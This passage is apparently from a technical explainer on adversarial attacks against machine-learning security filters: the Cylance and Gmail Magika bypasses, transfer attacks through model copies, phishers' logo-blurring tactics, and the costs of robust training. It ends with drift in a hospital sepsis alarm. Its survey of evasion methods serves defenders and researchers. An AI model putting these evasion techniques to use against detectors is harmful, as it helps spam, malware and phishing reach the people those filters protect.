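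Cylance released a fix on 21 July, three days after the announcement. The fix added checks for tampering, strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said the flaw was fully fixed, and SecurityWeek reported that the company played down its impact. But Skylight Cyber found in September that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and the CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features. CERT's note lists no CVE number for the flaw, although an unskilled attacker could use this bypass more easily than the one against Proofpoint. An operator who tracks only CVE entries and scores would have missed the more serious of the two problems.

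### Which changes an attacker may make

Both attacks are instances of one mathematical problem. Let f be the model, x the original input and y its correct answer. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker is allowed to use. The attacker looks for an input x′ such that

x′ ∈ S(x) and f(x′) ≠ y

Research on images usually defines S(x) so that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, because a person should still see the same picture. A spammer can add three paragraphs of ordinary business prose, as long as the message keeps its purpose, such as persuading the reader to open a link. But even a tiny change can defeat that purpose, for instance by altering one character of the link.

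The limit therefore has to come from the task. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) attack detectors of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. They allow only changes to a page's code that preserve its appearance and function, and search for the sequence of changes that lowers the detector's score most. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek instead give each feature a weight per unit of change, so that some alterations count more than others. With a maximum total added, S(x) would contain every message whose weighted changes stay within it. For a spam filter, an operator could set the limit at, say, 50 added words and no change to the link or the request for money.

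### Why attacks on a copy work on the original

An attack transfers when an input designed to fool one model also fools another. If both filters are linear, a copy that reproduces the original's scores must have similar weights, so words that lower the score in one usually lower it in the other. The match doesn't have to be exact, because the attacker can add extra words as a safety margin. If each word in the example above lowers the score by only 0.35 in the real filter, nine words leave it at +0.85 and the message is blocked, but twelve bring it to −0.2.

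Neural networks have no single weight per word, but one can calculate the gradient, which is how the error changes when each part of the input changes. An attacker can use it to find the most promising changes. Models that learn from similar data often have similar gradients, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the others. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such changes transfer to Magika, a model that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file. Gmail sends each file to a specialised malware scanner according to its type, so a PDF that Magika misidentifies can reach the wrong scanner.

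Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same version, so the researchers could attack the model directly. Changing 13 bytes fooled it in 90 per cent of cases, and the files still worked. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. They first had to remove the file extension, because Gmail's rules would otherwise have sent the file straight to the PDF scanner.

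They then supposed that Google had kept its production model secret and published only a retrained version. An attack built on one such copy succeeded only 35 per cent of the time with 10 changed bytes. Raff and colleagues cite other work in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time. But an attacker can train many copies and look for changes that fool all of them. Such changes exploit features the copies share, which the secret model probably has too. With enough copies, Nasr and colleagues came close to the success rate of a direct attack.

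### Measuring robustness

The basic measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the model first classified correctly that the attacker can turn into errors. The earlier filter caught 1,800 of 2,000 spam messages. If an attacker can get 900 of those 1,800 through by rewriting them, the attack success rate is 50 per cent, and recall under attack falls from 90 to 45 per cent.

Because this rate depends on the strength of the attack, testers plot success or accuracy against the amount of change they allow. Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes, while admitting that malware with 1,000 changed bytes is just as dangerous as malware with ten. The count is still useful for comparing defences:

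| Attack on Gmail's file-type model | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, ignoring whether the file still works | 5 | 90% |
| Direct, keeping the file in working order | 13 | 90% |
| Through one retrained copy | 10 | 35% |
| Through many copies, against the final hardened model | 50 | 20% |

A test must also include adaptive attacks, in which the tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes from each file, from the beginning, middle and end. When Nasr and colleagues secretly shifted the positions from which the model reads, attacks developed on a single copy of it became much less successful. They then developed attacks on up to 4,096 copies trained with randomly shifted positions, and the success rate rose above 90 per cent. Sending probe files to narrow down the secret positions reduced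 the resources the attack needed. A tester who had stopped at the first result would have recommended a defence that a well-funded attacker could overcome.

Giving random wrong verdicts to confuse anyone testing the filter fails for a similar reason. If the filter does this 10 per cent of the time, an attacker who sends each test message three times and takes the majority verdict is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. The operator also adds errors to everyone's mail. Lowd and Meek rejected this defence for both reasons.

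An operator can run a small version of these tests by training a copy of the filter on logged scores. The operator would then take a few hundred spam messages that the filter caught, add words that make the copy rate them as less like spam, and record how many get through after 10, 20 and 50 added words. For other kinds of model, the CERT Coordination Center recommends ready-made attack software such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

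### Training against the attack

The best-known way to make the model itself harder to fool is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ, the model's adjustable numbers, that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case error small:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

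L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the most damaging allowed change to each example. The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the model to withstand these changes. Since developers can't check every possible change, they approximate the inner maximum by running an attack on each example.

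A ten-step attack makes each training step take about eleven times as much computation. If every step of the attack also has to try a hundred candidate words or bytes, the factor reaches the hundreds. Raff and colleagues put the total at 100 to over 1,000 times the computation for an ordinary model, and the operator has to repeat it at every retraining.

Accuracy on normal inputs usually falls as well. When Nasr and colleagues trained Magika to withstand 10 changed bytes, its accuracy dropped from 99 to 97 per cent, and when they trained it to withstand 15, accuracy fell below 90 per cent. Accuracy falls because some useful clues are also easy to fake. For example, the word "agenda" is more common in legitimate mail, but a spam filter trained to withstand added words can no longer rely on it.

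The protection also covers only the changes that developers trained for. In the Magika tests, attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. Public leaderboards for robust models are similarly limited. They mostly rank image classifiers against small pixel changes, so a high position is weak evidence of how a model would handle a rewritten email. Whether robust training is worthwhile depends on how often real attackers use such methods and how much harm each successful attack does.

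### Cheaper measures

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail for non-existent addresses before it reaches their own servers, which stops the returned messages. Customers can also remove the score header without losing protection. Both are ordinary mail administration and cost almost nothing. An administrator can check for the leak by writing to an invented address at the company from an outside account and looking for scores in any reply. But hiding scores only slows an attacker down, since anyone with a mailbox behind the filter can still see which messages arrive, and Lowd and Meek's attacks needed only that information.

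Query limits have to be very strict to make a difference. At 100 test messages a day, whichever of Lowd and Meek's two testing methods needs fewer messages would take a month against naive Bayes, or a day for someone with 31 accounts. Montaruli and colleagues defeated their phishing detectors with just 30 queries each, though they could see the detector's confidence score every time. Limits don't affect an attacker who guesses from public texts, because that attacker sends no test messages. They are most useful when a wrong guess has serious consequences for the attacker or when the attacker has little to gain. Lowd and Meek observe that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million spam messages delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 mailboxes.

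Combining detectors helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs. If one detector misses half of the altered messages and another misses a fifth, together they miss a tenth, provided their errors are independent. Two models trained on the same mail will probably share many errors, for the same reason that attacks transfer. Pairing a model with a different kind of check, such as a sender's reputation or a list of known malware, is better. The CERT Coordination Center similarly advises companies that make security products to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

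Changing the model makes an attacker's knowledge of it outdated. Before retraining, the filters blocked 63 to 99.9 per cent less spam under Lowd and Meek's attacks. After the researchers retrained them on examples of the attack, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. This result is encouraging but somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, because the attacker in the experiment kept using the old word lists. In practice the benefit lasts until the attacker finds new words, so the defender has to retrain the filter faster than the attacker can find them.

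Google instead changed Gmail to scramble a file's bytes before Magika reads them, using a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method. Changing one byte of the file then alters several of the bytes that the model receives, and an attacker without the key cannot predict how. Nasr and colleagues report that this adds less than a microsecond per file and that one round reduces accuracy only slightly, though more rounds reduce it considerably. Even an attacker with 512 copies of the model, each trained with a different key, had little success. Someone who steals the model and key, or who can send a very large number of queries, could still succeed. It is unclear whether scrambling would suit a spam filter. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it works for Magika because file types differ so much, whereas a real invoice and a fake one may differ by only a few words.

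## How real phishers get past a detector, and when a robust model is worth its cost

Researchers carried out the attacks on Proofpoint, Cylance and Gmail, but whether an operator should pay for a more robust model depends on what criminals do, and there is far less evidence about that. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for web pages that were hard for its phishing detector to classify.

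### What the phishers had changed

Many recent phishing detectors compare a screenshot of a page with pictures of well-known brands' real pages. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra et al., 2023) describes one such detector, used at a company the paper calls Sigma. If a page closely resembles a brand's page but doesn't belong to the brand, the detector treats it as phishing. If it resembles no known brand, the detector lets it through, because it may belong to a business that Sigma does not track. Pages in between go to a queue for human analysts. To get through, a phisher therefore needs a page that people mistake for PayPal's, for example, but that the detector doesn't match to any brand.

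The detector in the field study also worked from images, with separate models for logos, general appearance and input forms. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at imitations of the 40 domains that phishers targeted most in July 2022. Of the hundreds of thousands of inputs that month, the detector was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers searched these screenshots for possible adversarial inputs and stopped after about 4,600 pages, when they had 100 candidates. The pages they discarded merely looked unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

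They then examined the 100 candidates for the likely cause of the detector's uncertainty:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Company name missing | 16 |
| Logo missing | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
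| Part of the page masked | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Most of the common tactics stop text-recognition software from reading the company's name, a trick that phishers have used for decades. Anyone with an image editor can do this without a copy of the model or any mathematics.

Some later papers overstate the finding. Draganovic and colleagues, for example, mention more than 9,000 "evasions" in a month, but these were only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, and most showed no sign of evasion. If the unread half of the queue resembled the half that the researchers read, the whole queue contained about 200 candidate evasions.

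The study also cannot rule out more sophisticated attacks. An attacker who uses gradients can make changes so small that people looking at screenshots would probably miss them. The researchers also did not see pages that the detector had confidently judged harmless, since these never reached the queue, so they would have missed any perfect evasion. A blurred logo may also be the result of careless copying rather than a deliberate trick. In the slides for a 2023 talk on the study, Apruzzese and colleagues answer whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence does show that simple changes can confuse a commercial detector, so phishers have little reason to try anything harder.

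### Pages that fool people as well

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people 18 phishing pages that Sigma's detector had not blocked outright, along with two genuine pages. They called the study a survey of website content and did not mention phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's web page. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five about 4.5. IT experts were no more suspicious than other participants at first, but were more suspicious in the second half.

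These ratings probably exaggerate the danger. Someone may agree that a screenshot looks like PayPal and still hesitate to type in a password. Most of the hundreds of pages Sigma supplied were crude, but the researchers deliberately included convincing ones. They also put the most convincing pages first, so the later drop in ratings could reflect worse forgeries, growing suspicion or both.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, told their 470 participants the study was about phishing, which makes people more alert than usual. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with genuine ones. The other half saw genuine pages, pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and pages from Apruzzese and colleagues' set of 100.

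| Type of phishing page | Share that participants recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| From the field study | 63% |
| Altered in the laboratory: typing errors added | 85% |
| Altered in the laboratory: three other changes | 50–56% |

The three other changes (extra images at the foot of the page, a visible password and a new background) fooled the researchers' detector without making people noticeably more suspicious. Real phishers' changes did make people more suspicious, but phishers can still benefit from them. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of ordinary phishing pages and half of those with a blurred logo. With Yuan and colleagues' recognition rates, an ordinary page would get past both the detector and the reader 2.5 per cent of the time, and a page with a blurred logo 18.5 per cent of the time. An operator with limited time should therefore work first on the pages that fool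 both, as Draganovic and colleagues recommend.

### What attackers can do in research and in practice

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can afford. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems in industry to find out how often researchers' assumptions hold. Only 4.1 per cent said that outsiders could both obtain the model and send it inputs, which a direct gradient attack requires. In 34.6 per cent of the systems, outsiders could send inputs and see the answers, which is enough for another kind of attack.

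Query limits also differed from what researchers assume. Of 11 published attacks of this second kind, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of participants reported a limit in that range. Access was usually all or nothing. No queries were allowed in 36.5 per cent of cases, fewer than 100 in 15.5 per cent, and any number in about the same share. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. But an attack that needs a few hundred queries also works on systems with higher limits, which together make up about 29 per cent of the sample.

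The survey covers AI systems of every kind, many of them internal, and about a fifth of participants skipped the question on queries. The average offers little reassurance to the operator of a spam filter, which has to accept messages from strangers, but it is probably reassuring for the operator of a model that forecasts stock levels from the company's own sales records.

Query counts are also a poor measure of the work involved. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams rewrote the code of ten phishing pages, without changing their appearance, to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and submitted their last entry on day 42. A solo contestant needed 608 queries but finished on day 12. Another team sent 9,982 queries, apparently by automating the work. All the teams could see each detector's score,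 whereas a phisher facing the detector in the field study would have had to buy the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

Laboratory results can overstate or understate how well attacks work. Wu et al. (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, found that attacks on commercial image-recognition services worked less well than papers reporting success rates above 95 per cent suggest. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) attacked two leading phishing detectors, PhishIntention and Dynaphish, and found them much less robust than their developers' tests had indicated. An operator therefore needs a test on the actual system.

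Most companies have not treated the problem as urgent. Raff and colleagues report that only six of 28 companies surveyed in 2020 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. That year, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues cite the forecast to show how little such warnings had changed practitioners' views.

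### The break-even point

Raff and colleagues turn the choice between an ordinary and a robust model into a comparison of expected costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The two models cost the same per input when

cₙ(1−p)(1−A) + cₐp = cₙ(1−p)(1−A+z) + cₐp(1−A+z)

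The left side is the ordinary model, which makes its usual errors on normal inputs and fails on every attack. The right side is the robust model, which errs at its own, slightly higher rate on normal inputs and attacks alike. Subtracting the errors that both models make on normal inputs leaves

cₐp = cₙ(1−p)z + cₐp(1−A+z)

Collecting the terms with z gives the largest loss of accuracy at which the robust model is still worth having:

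z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1−p) + cₐp)

With A at 95 per cent, p at 1 per cent and equal costs, z is 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, z is about 48 points. The table gives the break-even loss, in percentage points, for other values with the same A:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
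|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 33 | 80 |

Adversarial training protected Gmail's file-type model against ten changed bytes but lowered its accuracy by two points. A loss of that size would be too much in the first two rows if costs were equal, and in the first row even if attacks cost ten times as much. The largest values are too high to use in practice. A filter that lost 48 points would be wrong about more than half of normal mail, and no company would keep it running, even if the formula justified the loss.

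In their text, Raff and colleagues assume that a robust model stops every attack, whereas the equation lets some through. Neither version allows for attacks that fail against the ordinary model. An operator who has measured attack success rates can use them instead. If attacks succeed at rate s₀ against the ordinary model and s₁ against the robust one, the break-even loss becomes

z = cₐp(s₀ − s₁) / (cₙ(1−p))

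If robust training cuts attackers' success rate from 60 to 20 per cent, and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, it prevents 0.4 errors per 100 inputs. When all errors cost the same, the training is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy on the other inputs by less than about 0.4 percentage points.

A robust model also costs more to train, because it takes at least a hundred times the computation of an ordinary one. Raff and colleagues cite a range of $40 to $100,000 for training an ordinary model. Suppose a filter handles 10 million messages a quarter, with A at 95 per cent, p at 1 per cent, a two-point loss and ordinary errors that cost 10 cents each. By the original equation, if a successful attack also costs 10 cents, the robust model is $10,500 a quarter worse before training costs. If a successful attack costs $10, the robust model saves about $910,000 a quarter. One quarter's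 saving would cover $100,000 of extra training, but not $1 million.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models at present. This conclusion depends on their view that p is close to zero for most kinds of attack. The formula alone doesn't establish it, since a high enough cₐ reverses the result.

### Which attacks they consider realistic

Raff and colleagues rate each type of attack for an average company, according to how much the attacker knows:

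| Attack | Attacker knows little or only part of the system | Attacker has the model and its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |
| Copying the model or extracting its data | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" attacks are those that other tools already handle well. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the operator has been negligent. "Impractical" attacks require so much inside knowledge that an attacker who had it would choose an easier route. For example, someone with enough access to a hospital's systems to alter a scan so that a model gives a wrong result could alter the patient's record instead.

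The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the right-hand column understates the risk for some products. Outsiders obtained the Cylance and Gmail models without breaking in. Raff and colleagues make an exception for models that customers can take apart, and they consider robust training one of the few workable remedies in the Cylance case.

Raff and colleagues are less convincing on model theft. They argue that a thief gains little, because a stolen model is never better than the original. Copying a translation service that covers more than 100 languages, for example, would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times, once for each pair of languages. But Pearce and Landers wanted a copy of Proofpoint's filter only to practise on, and an inferior one was good enough. Raff and colleagues suggest differential privacy as a remedy, which adds random noise so that a model's answers reveal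 little about any one training example. They accept that this only slows down theft.

They consider poisoning unrealistic partly because an operator can check who labels the data and return to an earlier version.

### Defences outside the model

Raff and colleagues would rather reduce p than make the model robust. An operator can require a registered account, a payment card or a cryptographic key before anyone may query the model, which makes each attempt more expensive and easier to trace. Staff can investigate customers whose behaviour makes no sense, such as someone who appears to live in France but asks a translation service for many language pairs that don't include French. Hand-written rules and quarterly retraining also help. Labelling a random sample of inputs by hand gives an upper estimate of p.

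In the clearest criminal case that Raff and colleagues review, criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. They animated photographs of other people with deepfake software so that the faces seemed to respond to the camera, and obtained $77 million. A model trained to resist small pixel changes would not have helped much, since the pictures showed the right faces. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key for signing invoices.

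Facebook's defences against spam combine such measures in four layers, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe. Automation checks look for scripts and bots, which also makes it hard to send the thousands of test queries that many published attacks need. Access checks look for fake or stolen accounts, and activity checks look for behaviour unlike a normal user's, such as posting too fast. In the last layer, models examine the content itself. Many of the checks need no machine learning. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

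Restricting access helps mail filters and phishing detectors less, because strangers must be able to write to a company and anyone can put up a web page. But operators can limit what a successful phisher gains. For example, a passkey is a login credential tied to the genuine site's address, so it doesn't work on a copy. If staff can log in only with passkeys, a missed phishing page costs the company much less. This lowers cₐ, which weakens the case for a robust model just as lowering p does.

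### Why the calculation can change

The formula assumes a fixed p, but attackers use a method more once it works. When Skylight Cyber announced its bypass of Cylance's product, the trick became available to people who could never have found it themselves. If p rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the acceptable loss of accuracy at equal costs rises fiftyfold. An operator can't train and test a robust model overnight, so the relevant p is the highest one likely during the model's life rather than last month's. A robust model may also persuade attackers to go elsewhere, but the formula leaves out this benefit because it uses the same p for both models.

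The cost of an attack is just as uncertain. Most missed phishing messages do no harm, but a few are disastrous. If one in 10,000 leads to a loss of £1 million, the average loss is £100 per missed message, even though a typical month's records would show no losses. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank can often recover a loan it mistakenly granted to an honest customer, but not money a fraudster has already moved abroad.

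Estimates of p also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. The 200 or so candidates in the field study's queue amount to at most 0.1 per cent of the month's inputs, but this figure excludes every page the detector confidently passed, so it is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The incident database, which has only a handful of entries, also leaves out unnoticed attacks.

Cheaper attacks could change the result most. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part for criminals was building a tool, rather than computing an adversarial input. The tool had to produce many varied attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him to explain why companies gave the threat low priority. But AI agents that write and test code are now good at this kind of engineering, and they could probably also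 do much of the page rewriting that took the contest's teams weeks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen other kinds of attack become cheaper. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were faster and more persistent because they were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had similarly said that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise describes AI as unlikely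 to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

These warnings concern break-ins to computer systems, so they are only indirect evidence about evasion, but they are consistent with the field study, in which criminals preferred simple methods that worked. The most likely early effect on phishing detectors is therefore many more blurred logos and reworded pages, each slightly different, rather than a sudden shift to gradient-based attacks. Training a model against tiny pixel changes would do little to catch these pages. Training it on pages with altered logos and names would help more, and an operator can measure the benefit with the same kind of test.

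Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest route for attackers as companies improve their ordinary security, so they argue that robustness belongs in long-term plans. They advise three groups to begin now: governments and their suppliers, organisations such as banks where a single successful attack pays well, and companies whose models end up inside other companies' products. These organisations should first list their models and the plausible attacks on each, then use robust training only where the risk is highest.

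## How the pandemic disturbed a hospital sepsis alarm

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a machine-learning sepsis alarm that had begun to issue alerts much more often in the first weeks of COVID-19. The hospital's patients no longer resembled the ones in the model's training data, though nobody had attacked or altered the model.

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to a severe infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and need to start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. The alarm, called the Epic Sepsis Model, comes with the patient-record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts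 staff if the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. The first version, from 2018, was a logistic regression. Like a linear spam filter, it adds up weighted features, then converts the sum into a risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

### A weak alarm before the pandemic

In June 2021 researchers at Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, set the threshold at 6 and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. The results work out as follows:

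| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The alarm's recall was 33 per cent and its precision 12 per cent. Of the 843 patients it caught, 660 received antibiotics in time and 183 did not.

The researchers also measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They found 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic identifying sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dating its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model trained on such labels partly learns to predict what clinicians already suspect.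 Epic's model even used antibiotics as a feature (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults that examined this problem. Dutta and colleagues report that the tool's AUROC in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

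Epic disputed the 2021 results. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes its reply that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the usual tuning. Epic argued that their low threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the model's use was associated with a 4 per cent reduction in sepsis mortality.

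Precision does depend on the threshold, as Epic says, but 6 was within the range Epic recommended. That threshold already missed about two-thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. Changing the threshold also could not have improved the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. The hospital's alarm therefore already had low accuracy when the pandemic began.

### Alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

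Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked this complaint against scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of each one's first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

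| Days since first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 to −15 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| −7 to −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the sixth, alerts rose by 43 per cent although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Alerts as a share of patients rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. If the drop had consisted entirely of patients who never set off the alarm, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a share of 14 per cent. The rest of the rise to 21 per cent came from additional alerts.

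It is less certain whether those additional alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them spurious and explain that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One member of the group chairs the Michigan committee that switched the alarm off, so they knew the case first-hand, but their letter gives no accuracy figures. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy either, but they point out that more than a quarter of patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have concerned dangerously ill people. Even a correct alert may have been of limited use to the nurses, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures mainly for bacterial infections.

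A hand-written rule would have been vulnerable to the same change. Older sepsis alarms used simple criteria that include temperature, so a virus that fills a hospital with feverish patients sets off those alarms too.

### Three kinds of change

Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, which here are patients' features. When a hospital cancels planned operations, for example, it sees fewer patients with normal blood pressure, but a patient with given measurements may be just as likely to have sepsis as before. The model's predictions can then stay correct, unless the new patients are of a kind that was rare in its training data.

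Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, can also change while septic patients and healthy ones each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule,

odds of sepsis given x = (how much more common x is among septic patients) × (overall odds of sepsis)

A change in prevalence alters only the last factor, by the same proportion for every patient. The model therefore still ranks patients correctly, but it either overestimates or underestimates everyone's risk.

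Concept drift is a change in the relation between x and y. It does the most harm when the first factor on the right changes, because the ranking is then wrong as well. A fever that once pointed to a bacterial infection may now point to a virus. Technology can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues mention new, more sensitive tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage, which changed what a detectable level means. An update to the record software can change a variable's definition without notice.

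The pandemic probably brought all three changes at once. Finlayson and colleagues instead sort changes by cause (technology, population and setting, or behaviour), which helps an operator decide whom to ask for advance warning. For example, the IT department knows about software updates, and the finance department knows when insurers begin to pay more for sepsis than for other diagnoses. Doctors then record sepsis more often.

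### How prevalence changes the value of an alarm

Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who correctly get no alarm. With recall r, specificity s and prevalence π,

precision = rπ / (rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

If an alarm with 80 per cent recall and 90 per cent specificity monitors 1,000 patients, and 10 per cent of them have sepsis, it detects 80 of the 100 cases and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 other patients, so about 47 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only 2 per cent have sepsis, it detects 16 of the 20 cases and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 other patients, so about 14 per cent are correct. Staff then have to check about seven flagged patients to find one case, instead of about two, even though the alarm's error rates are unchanged, as in the spam example.

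A lower prevalence alone cannot explain what happened in 2020, because in this example it reduces total alarms from 170 to 114. Two other explanations fit equally well. If prevalence had risen to 15 per cent with the error rates unchanged, the alarm would have flagged 20.5 per cent of patients, and 59 per cent of those alerts would have been correct. If prevalence had been 2 per cent and specificity had dropped to about 81 per cent, the alarm would have flagged the same share of patients, but only 8 per cent of the alerts would have been correct. An operator who only counts alerts can't tell whether sepsis has become more common or the alarm has become less accurate.

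### Measuring drift

A common measure of drift is the population stability index. The operator divides a feature into ranges and compares the share of patients in each range during a reference period, pᵢ, with the current share, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose 70 per cent of patients used to have a normal temperature, 20 per cent a mild fever and 10 per cent a high fever, and the shares are now 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The three terms are 0.067, 0.041 and 0.069, which add up to about 0.18. No term can be negative, so changes in different ranges never cancel out. Analysts often treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, but these limits are conventions and do not measure harm.

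If the operator divides patients into those with and without a sepsis alert, the rise from 9 to 21 per cent in the share with an alert gives an index of only 0.10. This would barely have counted as a shift, although the change led a hospital to switch off its alarm. Dividing the scores into finer ranges can only raise the index, but the result then depends on where the operator sets the boundaries.

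The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no ranges. For every possible value it compares the share of old measurements at or below that value with the share of new ones, and it takes the largest gap. If 80 per cent of last year's patients had a temperature of at most 37.5 degrees and 65 per cent of this week's do, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. With n measurements in each group, a gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it exceeds roughly

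1.36 × √(2/n)

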